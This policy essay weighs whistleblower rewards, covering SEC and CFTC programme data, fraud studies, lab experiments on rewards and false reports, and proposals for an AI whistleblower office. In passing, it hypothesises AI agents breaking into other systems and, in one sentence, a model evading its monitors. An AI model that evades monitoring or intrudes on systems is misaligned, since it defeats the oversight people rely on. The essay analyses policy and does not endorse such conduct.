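The decline may not last. Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) links that year's slowdown to a 17% cut in the agency's staff and new priorities. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says case counts and dollar amounts are not the most telling measures of enforcement. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders see the past year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. Those priorities lean towards fraud against ordinary investors, and it isn't clear that a developer's misleading statement about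 safety tests would rank highly.

### The CFTC programme

The CFTC's programme works in much the same way, paying 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Unlike the SEC, the CFTC lets people send an anonymous tip without a lawyer, although they need one to claim an award anonymously, according to Outten & Golden. The CFTC is also much smaller. It received 1,697 tips in fiscal 2025, according to whistleblower.law's *The CFTC's 2025 Whistleblower Report*.

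The CFTC's payments are also uneven. It awarded $390 million in 55 orders between the programme's creation in 2010 and September 2025, Whistleblower Network News reports. In September 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reported a total that matches the SEC's for the whole year, but the two sums are separate. Of the CFTC's total, five people shared more than $8 million in June and ten received more than $150 million between July and September, according to summaries by Newsroom America.

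On 23 November the CFTC awarded over $11 million to another 14 people, all in one case. Raagnee Beri, who directs its whistleblower office, said they had stood out from "dozens of other witnesses", according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). The average award was a little under $800,000. Insiders who report on the same case have to share the award, and those whose help matters less may get nothing.

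In September 2026 the CFTC also adopted a presumption of 30% for awards of $5 million or less, similar to the SEC's. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Seeks Faster Tipster Payouts for Awards Below $5 Million* (2026) reports that about 82% of the agency's past awards were in this range, and that the CFTC wants to save the time its lawyers spend calculating each one. Faster payment matters to a whistleblower who has lost a job. But the rule does not apply to awards above $5 million, which account for most of the money.

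The CFTC has awarded whistleblowers more than $590 million since 2014, in cases that recovered over $5.1 billion, according to *CFTC Issues $11M in Awards to 14 Whistleblowers* (Smoak, 2026). The awards equal about 12% of the money recovered, close to the bottom of the legal range.

The CFTC pays for both awards and its whistleblower office from one fund. It can normally add money only when the balance is no higher than $100 million, so it can't save up in good years for a very large award. In 2021 the agency expected an award big enough to empty the fund, which would have left the office unable to pay its staff. Congress responded in July by letting the CFTC move up to $10 million into a separate account for the office's running costs. In October the agency awarded nearly $200 million to one person.

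The limit remains, and whistleblower.law still describes a structural flaw that only Congress can fix. The fund held $212.7 million at the end of September 2025. The awards announced from June to November 2026 total about $169 million, which would use up four-fifths of that balance before any new deposits.

Whistleblower Network News reports that 30% of the CFTC's open investigations involved whistleblowers. This is a better measure of the programme's usefulness than any of the totals above because it covers tips that investigators are using now, before their cases end. However, it doesn't show how many of these investigations would have started without a tip.

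### Do rewards bring out more fraud?

The agencies' figures can't show whether people report because of the money, since some would have come forward anyway. Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of the money by comparing places, industries or periods in which the rewards differed.

Many of these studies use the False Claims Act, a much older law against defrauding the federal government. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to take it over. The person receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the suit, and 25% to 30% if they win without the government.

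Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Excluding the cases that companies revealed themselves, employees exposed about 17%, reporters and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

They then compared health care with other industries. Fraud in health care usually cheats government insurance programmes, so an employee who reports it can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Rewards could explain part of this gap, but so could the number of employees who are able to see the fraud. A false medical bill leaves records that many clerks and nurses can see, while a false entry in a company's accounts may be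 visible to only a few people in finance.

The study's findings on retaliation are discouraging. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These are the employees' own accounts, and people who stayed anonymous may have done better.

The sample also contains only frauds that somebody caught. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, tries to estimate the rest. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, investors and reporters examined the old accounts with unusual suspicion, which made hidden frauds more likely to be found. By comparing these companies with others, the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. If employees expose 17% of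 those, they expose no more than about 6% of all fraud. AI safety has no comparable estimate, because no event has forced a fresh inspection of many developers at once.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to measuring the effect of money itself. Federal appeals court rulings on the False Claims Act sometimes make suing more or less rewarding, and each ruling applies only in that court's part of the country, so the researchers could compare suits in affected regions with suits elsewhere, before and after a ruling. Where the incentives increased, people filed more suits. The government also investigated suits for longer and took over a larger share of them, and more of them ended in a settlement.

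The government took over a larger share of suits, which is good evidence against critics who expect extra money to attract weak or invented claims. If such claims had made up most of the new suits, that share should have fallen. A settlement doesn't prove fraud, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The government's decision to take over a suit is more convincing, because its lawyers have seen the evidence and have other uses for their time.

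The result may not carry over fully to the SEC. A person who sues under the False Claims Act normally needs a lawyer to work for years for a share of the recovery, and a lawyer paid that way will reject a hopeless case. But anyone can send the SEC a tip online in a few minutes, and two people did so about 12,000 times in a year.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call and colleagues (2018) found that whistleblower involvement was associated with higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for employees. This is probably partly because inside documents help prosecutors. But employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties even without a whistleblower.

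Rewards might do more good by discouraging fraud than by exposing it, since a manager who thinks a colleague could earn millions by reporting may decide not to cheat. This deterrent effect is hard to measure because a reward can change both the amount of fraud and the share that investigators find. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds and investigators catch 33. With a reward in place, companies commit 70 and investigators catch two-thirds of them, or 47. Fraud has fallen by 30%, but the official count has risen by more than 40%.

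*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that were already exposed under state law. Some states had false claims laws that could reward people who reported fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund held shares, so Dodd-Frank changed little for those companies. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies, compared with the rest. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths after 2010, when other parts of Dodd-Frank and the aftermath of the financial crisis also changed many things.

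Wilde (2017) found that companies accused by an employee whistleblower later reported their finances more honestly and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies, for at least two years. The accusations may have caused this, or employees may tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, after which it would usually decline anyway.

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, unconvinced by the American experience, advised Parliament against rewards, saying there was no evidence that they increased the number or quality of reports. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) replied in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* that such official objections often lacked evidence or contradicted independent research. The studies of False Claims Act suits support the claim that money increases reporting. The 2014 advice also looks weaker now that Britain's tax authority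 has its own reward scheme.

Platt (2023) obtained records from the agencies for *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* and found that much of the award money went to clients of a small group of experienced lawyers, some of whom had worked at the SEC. These lawyers may choose the best cases and present them well, which would help investigators who have thousands of tips to read. But the pattern could also mean that an insider with strong evidence and no contacts is less likely to get the SEC's attention.

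These studies tested whether money helps expose fraud, which usually has a victim who lost a measurable sum. None of them looked at warnings about a dangerous technology. Laboratory experiments can test other motives for reporting, and whether the offer of money weakens the moral motive.

### What the programmes can reach at AI developers

The SEC can act if a developer misleads investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This rule already applied to private companies when they sold shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes the rule more important, because a listed company has to make many more statements to investors, first in its listing documents and then in regular reports. An employee could be able to prove that one of these statements is false. The listing also brings Anthropic's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley,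 which gives them some protection if they report suspected investor fraud only to a manager.

The hypothetical engineer has a strong case because the company made a specific claim about its tests and the emails contradict it. The case would be much weaker if the company had never mentioned outside testing. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence, even about something important, doesn't violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. An omission is a violation only if it makes something the company did say misleading, or if another rule requires disclosure.

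Warnings about future risk fall in between. Suppose a company tells investors that its agents "could" break into other people's systems when they have already done so. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, a federal appeals court in California held that investors could sue over a similar statement because it presented something that had already happened as merely possible. An employee who knew when an undisclosed incident happened could supply the evidence needed for such a case.

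Materiality is often the harder test. A breach that costs a company $5 million may matter little to investors if the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even if the breach alarms AI researchers. The insider would have to argue that it could hurt investors in other ways, such as by losing the company large contracts, prompting new regulation or damaging its reputation for safety. This argument is easier to make when the developer markets itself as more careful than its competitors.

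The penalty also has to exceed $1 million. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them, so an insider whose tip had led to both cases would have earned no award.

Staff of a listed developer also risk breaking insider trading law if they know of a serious hidden problem and sell shares before reporting it. Selling would protect them from a fall in the share price, but the SEC could then treat them as suspects as well as informants.

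The CFTC has far less to do with AI developers. An insider might give it evidence that a company's trading agents had manipulated a futures market. It also oversees the event contracts traded on prediction markets. The False Claims Act may be more useful, since the government buys AI systems. If a developer told an agency that a model had passed a required safety test when it hadn't, an employee could sue over the payments.

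These programmes don't cover a danger that nobody has lied about. If the company in LawAI's bioweapon example didn't mislead investors, the safety tester has no information that the SEC would pay for. Even if the company did mislead them, the SEC could order it to pay money and correct its statements, probably years later, but has no power to withdraw the model.

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising investors less. A company that says it tests every model takes on a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. SB 53 limits this strategy by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework whatever they tell investors, but it offers no award to employees who report violations.

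## Experiments on paying for reports, and the problem of false ones

Laboratory experiments let researchers see how much misconduct goes unreported and how many accusations are lies, which studies of real fraud can't show. Researchers give some participants a chance to cheat, let others report them, and pay for reports in some sessions but not in others. These experiments address whether money brings out more true reports, whether it brings out more false ones, and whether it crowds out the moral motive for reporting.

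### Does money bring out more true reports?

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided 471 students in California into members of the public and small firms, each with a manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which benefited the employees but cost each of six members of the public $1. An employee who reported this lost $2.50, and the manager lost $7. In sessions with a reward, the employee also received $5, for a net gain of $2.50.

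The researchers also varied between sessions whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime cost them money, and whether they could send reporters a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to report.

| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
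| Public aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of the harm, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

A monetary reward raised reporting by 30 to 40 percentage points in three of the four conditions and had no effect in the other. There were very few people in that condition, where five of 22 employees would report without the reward and five of 24 with it.

Schmolke and Utikal (2025), in *Whistleblowing*, compared rewards, fines for staying silent, and a simple command to report. All three increased reporting, and fines had the largest effect. They also found that people hurt by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or profited from it. Employees who own shares in the AI developer they work for are often among those who profit.

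*Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (Shipman, 2015) describes research by Eileen Taylor and a colleague, which found that strong protection against retaliation encouraged reports inside a company. Money did not necessarily encourage them, at least not right away.

### When money weakens the moral motive

In the first section's model, a reward adds pR to the insider's side of the inequality but may reduce M, the moral value of reporting. If an offer worth $50,000 on average makes an engineer feel like a bounty hunter and lowers M by $80,000, the engineer is less likely to report than with no offer. A small reward is therefore riskier than a large one, because it can reduce M by as much while adding less money.

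Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, used a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards, protection from retaliation, a legal duty to report and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting. This was most likely when the misconduct offended people's ethics, which gave them a strong reason to report it without being paid.

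The participants were predicting their own behaviour, which is easier than reporting a real colleague. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin ran an experiment that asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some were offered money for reporting an absence. Fiorin also gave some of them examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, and promised others not to forward their reports to the government.

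When reports could have consequences, offering a reward lowered the share of employees who reported a peer's absence from 15% to 10%. When reports had no consequences, the reward raised it from 6% to 12%. Fiorin concludes that the employees wanted to reduce absence but objected to being paid for harming their peers.

This is the best evidence of crowding out, because the colleagues and the possible penalties were real. It may not apply equally to every report about an AI developer. An award for revealing that a company misled investors might feel less like betrayal than an award for naming a teammate who skipped a test.

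An award programme can also discourage people whom it would never pay. In the experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, financial incentives reduced reporting in certain contexts. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), which discusses this research, notes that some programmes have a minimum threshold. The American tax authority's programme, for example, requires at least $2 million to be in dispute. If the offer makes employees see reporting as a way to earn money, those who know of a smaller violation may decide that reporting it isn't worth the trouble. The same problem would arise with dangers at AI developers that break no law and so don't qualify for an award.

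Butler and colleagues tested for a different form of crowding out and didn't find it. They had expected that rewards might make reporters look greedy, so that the prospect of public judgement would motivate them less. Across the experiment, members of the public sent approval 63% of the time and disapproval 4% of the time, and were no harsher towards reporters who had earned a reward. The researchers suggest that people may take a reward as a sign that society considers reporting the right thing to do.

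The researchers did find a hint of crowding out when the public knew about the harm but couldn't send messages, the one condition where money had no effect. They suggest that employees may have had a stronger moral reason to report in this case, which the reward then displaced. They call this explanation speculation, as they had not designed the experiment to test it.

Some designs may avoid the conflict. Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested prosocial rewards, which benefit someone other than the reporter. These rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash did. There was weak evidence that they worked by making reporting seem more moral.

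Crowding out matters more if most whistleblowers have moral motives to begin with. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found apparent moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. The cases were famous and successful, and whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as unselfish. But the paper also cites a study of people who sued drug companies under the False Claims Act and could have received a large share of the recovery. They named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Evidently people can have moral motives even when a reward is available, at least among those who went ahead.

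Atiq argues in the Yale Law Journal that when payment crowds out a moral motive for reporting, the loss is bad in itself, even if reporting doesn't fall. A regulator trying to uncover a hidden danger would probably accept that loss, since the practical concern is losing reports.

### Protection and false reports

Employees in the California experiment could report a manager only if the manager had broken the law, so the experiment provides no evidence about false reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) deals mainly with false reports. It tests job protection instead of cash, but protection can also tempt people to lie.

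In the experiment, 600 students in Hamburg played a game in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer could gain money by harming the third party. The employee could report the employer whether or not the employer had done so, and the prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation, which would reveal the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. Half of the employees were less productive than their potential replacements, so their employers had a financial reason to dismiss them.

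The researchers compared three main rules. In the table, the lower figure in each range is for the more productive employees.

| Rule | Reported real misconduct | Reported falsely | Reports investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64–76% | 14–23% | 93% |
| Protection for anyone who reports | 89–97% | 38–81% | 65% |
| Protection only if an investigation confirms the report | 80–92% | 5–19% | 79% |

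Protecting everyone who reported revealed more real misconduct, but it also let unproductive employees save their jobs by lying, and 81% of them were willing to. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors, who had to pay for each investigation, responded by investigating fewer reports.

This cancelled the benefit. The chance that misconduct would be reported, averaged over both kinds of employee, rose from 70% to 93%. But prosecutors responded less to reports, so the chance that a report would lead to an investigation of that misconduct fell from about 65% to 60%. Employers misbehaved no less than they had without protection.

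Some people lied even though they had little to gain, since employers almost never dismissed productive employees who stayed silent. Of the 44 people who played a productive employee with an honest employer under this rule, ten always filed a false report and 16 never did. Those who always lied were more averse to risk, so they may have wanted insurance against an unlikely dismissal. In another version, every investigation also cost the employer money, but this didn't make employees more honest.

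Protecting only people whose reports turned out to be true removed the temptation to report falsely, and the fall in true reports was too small to distinguish from chance. Mechtenberg and colleagues still do not recommend this rule as policy, because real investigations are slow and sometimes wrong. They mention a German geriatric nurse who lost her job after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights found in her favour. When investigations in the experiment were set to miss 30% of misconduct, employers misbehaved more.

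The SEC's awards resemble the stricter rule, since a whistleblower earns money only if a case succeeds. Laws that protect anyone who reasonably believes wrongdoing occurred are closer to the looser rule. So the experiment gives more reason to worry about false reports from job protection than from awards. The field studies of the False Claims Act also suggest that larger rewards don't mainly attract weak claims.

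### The same problem with automatic investigations

Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, ran a similar experiment with 147 students, but an authority automatically investigated every report. They tested immunity, which prevented a manager from taking money from an employee who had reported, and anonymity, which kept the report secret until the manager had decided how to treat the employee.

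| Protection | Would report real embezzlement | Would report falsely | Managers who embezzled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% |

With both protections, people became four times as willing to lie, yet embezzlement almost disappeared. The authority investigated every report, so false ones could not weaken its response. In Hamburg's earlier experiment, prosecutors could ignore reports and often did. Protection therefore seems to deter misconduct only if someone has the means and the will to keep investigating.

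The figures also imply that about four-fifths of reports were true without protection, but only about one in eight with both protections. The share fell largely because little embezzlement was left to report, so a regulator who looked only at the share would wrongly think the system was failing.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of immunity. Everyone played eight rounds without it and then eight with it, so managers may also have learned over time that embezzling didn't pay. Only 19 managers faced anonymous reporting. Immunity also reduced cooperation in a later stage that could benefit both manager and employee. With anonymity alone, 34% of managers chose to cooperate, compared with 17% when immunity was added.

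### How false reports weaken deterrence

*Whistleblowing*, a survey of the research by Bigus and Momsen (2023), reports that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may also have unwanted side effects. Givati (2016) analyses one of these in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, where a successful false report makes a company less willing to obey the law.

The reason is that a fine deters a company only if obeying the law makes the fine less likely. In a simple version of the argument, a company obeys if

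G < (a − b)F

A company gains by breaking the rule but risks a fine, and it can also be fined when it obeys. A reward that raises the chance of a fine by the same amount in both cases leaves the incentive to obey unchanged.

Suppose the fine is $10 million, a is 40% and b is 5%. The company will obey as long as breaking the rule would gain it less than $3.5 million. If a reward raises a to 60% and b to 10%, that limit rises to $5 million, so the reward improves deterrence. But if b rises to 30% instead, the limit falls to $3 million. The company then faces more fines but has less reason to obey. An AI developer in this position might release a model without finishing its safety tests, since finishing them would do little to protect it from punishment.

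A false report that investigators reject uses up their time but doesn't raise b, so accurate investigations are crucial. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, conclude that rewards work only if the legal system is precise enough, and that regulators have to balance them against penalties for false reports and the standard of proof. When the risk of retaliation is severe, both rewards and penalties for lying need to be larger. They also note that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American programmes.

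An honest engineer with incomplete evidence may fear that a court will mistake an error for a lie, and tougher penalties for lying increase that fear.

### Why investigating every report can expose the reporter

Automatic investigation can expose the person who reported, a risk the Hamburg students didn't face. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies a manager who can threaten to retaliate if an investigation begins. If the authorities investigate every report and never investigate without one, the manager knows that an investigation means someone talked. Anonymity then won't protect employees if only one or two of them knew about the problem.

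A manager's threat to retaliate can silence employees so effectively that the manager never has to carry it out. As Mechtenberg and colleagues summarise the theory, the best policy for protecting reporters limits how closely investigations follow reports. The authorities should sometimes investigate when nobody has reported anything, and sometimes leave a report alone, so that an investigation reveals less about whether someone reported.

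Suppose a regulator oversees 100 companies and receives reports about ten. If it inspects only those ten, each can conclude that it has an informer. If it inspects eight of the ten and another 16 chosen at random, only a third of the inspected companies have one. A manager who punishes the most likely suspect after every inspection will usually punish someone who stayed silent. This harms the manager and gives employees less reason to think that silence will protect them.

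The regulator has to pay for 14 more inspections, and two reports go without an inspection for now. That delay could be unacceptable if a report warns of imminent danger. Routine audits would provide some of the same cover for people who report, because a developer that expects inspectors every few months can infer less from a visit.

### When are more reports worth having?

A regulator deciding whether to offer a reward has to compare the extra true reports with the cost of checking the extra false ones. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 insiders have seen a company conceal a real danger. Without a reward, 30% of those 50 report it, and 2% of the other 950 file a false report, deliberately or by mistake. With a reward, 60% of the 50 report the danger, and 6% of the 950 file a false report.

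| Result | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 15 | 30 |
| False reports | 19 | 57 |
| Share of reports that are true | 44% | 34% |
| Checks for each true report | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The reward doubles the number of true reports, though each report is less likely to be true. Investigators must check 53 more reports to find the extra 15 true ones, or about 3.5 checks for each. The reward is worthwhile if confirming a true report is worth more than about 3.5 times the cost of a check.

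Suppose a confirmed report is worth $1 million to the public in harm avoided. If a check costs $20,000, the reward produces $15 million in benefit for about $1 million of extra checking. If a check costs $400,000, the extra checking costs $21 million, which is more than the benefit. The reward breaks even at about $283,000 per check.

An investigator might need only a few days to find out whether managers promised investors a test that never took place. Checking a claim that a model can evade its monitors might require access to the model, a lot of computing power and several weeks of work by scarce experts. The same reward could therefore be good policy for the first claim and poor policy for the second. The burden of a check should also include the harm that an investigation does to people who did nothing wrong.

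Many regulators can't check more reports when more arrive. If investigators can check only 34 reports and choose them at random, they find all 15 true ones without the reward but only about 12 with it, even though twice as many people have told the truth.

Better sorting can reverse this. Suppose a quick first look lets staff discard half of the false reports, but they also wrongly discard one true report in ten. With the reward, 27 true reports and about 28 false ones would remain. Staff would then find 16 or 17 true reports with the same 34 checks, slightly more than without the reward. The SEC has to do this kind of sorting on a much larger scale.

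The example holds the amount of concealment fixed. If companies conceal less because they expect employees to report, there will be fewer true reports, but the reward will be more valuable than the table suggests.

### Student subjects, small stakes and clear wrongdoing

These experiments show how people respond to incentives better than they predict how many AI insiders will report. In California, students earned $29 on average, and their reward was certain and twice the cost of reporting. In the first section's example, the engineer who considered an award faced expected costs of $600,000. To match that ratio, the award's expected value would have to be $1.2 million, which means an award of $24 million if the chance of payment is 5%.

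The participants also had little to lose socially, since they hadn't known their manager for years and didn't have careers in the same small industry. Butler and colleagues tried to create loyalty by having the members of each firm solve puzzles together first, and this did make them cooperate more. But the employees stated in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Only 8% of managers then broke it, and someone actually paid to report a manager in just three of 103 firms. Other research suggests that effects found by asking for decisions in advance also appear when people respond in the moment, though asking in advance may miss the fear and anger of a real case.

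Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, reviewed the four main methods for studying whistleblowing: imagined scenarios, people's memories, staged situations and economic games. Each has weaknesses, and with some, people are more likely to give answers that make them look good. Fischer and Gollwitzer want researchers to use all four on the same people to see whether the results agree. Wallmeier and Promann are more optimistic about laboratory evidence, citing studies in which unethical behaviour in the lab correlated strongly with behaviour outside it.

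The biggest difference between these games and the situation at AI developers is that everyone in the games knew what counted as wrongdoing. The employee saw exactly what the employer had done, so someone who filed a false report knew it was false. An insider at an AI developer may see only a worrying test result, and honest experts may disagree about whether it shows a danger. Most false reports from such insiders would probably be mistakes, which a penalty for lying would do little to prevent.

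Some mistaken reports are still worth making. Suppose ten engineers at different companies each find a flaw that has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If all ten report, about seven will be wrong. But if discovering a real danger is worth $1 million and checking a report costs $100,000, checking all ten costs $1 million and brings an expected benefit of $3 million. A programme that punished the seven, or barred them from future awards, would also discourage the other three.

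Investigating a report may not settle whether it is true, either. In the main versions of the Hamburg game, prosecutors who paid for an investigation always learned the truth. But two competent teams could test the same AI model for weeks and still disagree about whether an employee's warning was true, and a regulator would have to decide which team to believe before it could pay anyone.

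## Proposals to pay for reports about AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act impose safety duties on AI developers, but none pays people who report violations. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would pay for reports. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay for reports of illegal chip exports.

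### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which is more theoretical. They wanted evidence about real people because economists had shown that the best policy depends on why whistleblowers report.

They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so they don't include the OpenAI and Meta leaks. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports. When information was missing, they give a range whose lower end counts only the confirmed cases.

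| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had an apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The 27% with a financial motive were eight of the 30 people. Only five of the eight hoped for money from outside their organisation, and four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people an award would attract.

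Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. An AI whistleblower office should therefore expect to hear from people whose employers have already ignored or punished them. All four whistleblowers who sought anonymity got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked to publishers, were later exposed.

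The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only famous reports that succeeded, so it can't show how people who report differ from people who stay silent. Suppose 200 people discover wrongdoing and 30 report it, 26 of them for moral reasons. If 148 of the 170 who stay silent feel the same moral concern, then about 87% of each group feels it, and it doesn't explain who reported.

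Fame distorts other figures too. Journalists can tell a better story about a whistleblower whose identity is known, so anonymous whistleblowers probably make up much more than 13% of the total. Retaliation also makes a better story, which could inflate the retaliation figure. On the other hand, people who expected the worst retaliation may never have reported.

Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording earlier reports that had failed and by looking for colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but kept quiet. They found too little information on those colleagues to publish. Their results are better evidence of what whistleblowers can go through than of what would make more people report.

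### What the office would do

The proposed office would serve the whole AI industry. It would receive and investigate reports, pay awards and protect whistleblowers. Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for it.

Two recommendations concern money. The office should pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, as the SEC and CFTC do, and penalties should be large enough to make breaking the law unprofitable. If a violation is worth $100 million to a company and the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Beri and Baker suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless AI penalties are very large, because AI staff may give up lucrative careers and risk being shunned in a small industry. This follows Givati's theory of rewards, in which the best award rises with both the company's gain from the violation and how much the whistleblower stands to lose.

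Beri and Baker also recommend a ban on retaliation, which the government would ideally enforce without waiting for a complaint, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. Four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats, including three who worked for private companies. They also suggest visas for informants abroad, since the AI industry depends on factories and suppliers in many countries.

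People should be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The office should have strong cybersecurity because a list of informants at the leading AI companies would attract hackers.

The other four recommendations are meant to make people trust the office enough to use it:

- Enough staff and money to process reports well. Critics of the SEC's programme say that 30 to 50 employees can't properly sort tens of thousands of tips a year.
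- Publicity, including mandatory training for people in the industry, since the SEC and CFTC programmes both started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them.
- Public endorsements from officials and industry leaders. In at least 40% of the cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act.
- An advice service, which could help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Many whistleblowers are under great stress. In a study of 26 people who reported drug companies, half had stress-related health problems.

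The advice service may be especially useful in AI, where an engineer with a worrying test result often can't tell whether it reveals a violation. The service would need to keep its advice confidential, even from the office's own investigators, because otherwise people who were unsure would have a reason not to ask.

Beri and Baker warn against introducing very high penalties and awards all at once, because AI companies might use a generous award programme as a reason to refuse audits. They think it may be better to start with a few laws and add others later.

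### An award for reports of chip smuggling

Beri and Baker proposed a whistleblower programme for export controls, among other uses, and Congress has made the most progress on this one. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), which would create an award programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

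Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* describes a programme in which a person whose original information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Fines for export violations would pay for the awards and for running the programme.

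The argument for an award is that outsiders have difficulty detecting smuggling. Lawfare gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. TSMC reported a violation to the American authorities only after a research firm, TechInsights, found that a chip sold by the Chinese company Huawei seemed to come from TSMC's factories. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

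This kind of violation suits a percentage award because shipping records and customer lists can prove it, and the maximum civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction. An illegal sale worth $100 million could therefore bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. But the whistleblower would get nothing if the fine fell on a foreign smuggling network that never paid. A small exporter could also learn from the 60-day rule that one of its employees had reported it.

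The bill has wide support but hasn't become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A month later, Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed the bill unanimously. It was still waiting in the House on 11 June, when *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), from the law firm behind whistleblower.law, urged its passage.

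Other chip bills have since moved ahead of the whistleblower award bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to Congress's annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and reports that they got the last approval they needed on 3 December. The whistleblower award is not among them, and its sponsors will have to start again unless the House passes it by 3 January 2027.

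Even if the proposed award becomes law, it will do little for most insiders at AI developers. It would pay someone who reported that a company was illegally sending chips to China, but not someone who reported that the company had skipped a safety test.

### What a percentage would pay under AI laws

Safety laws would need their own whistleblower awards. The table shows the SEC's award percentages applied to the maximum fines under three existing laws. The European figures are for a hypothetical developer with annual worldwide sales of €10 billion.

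| Violation | Largest fine | Award of 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000–$900,000 |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | $100,000–$300,000 |
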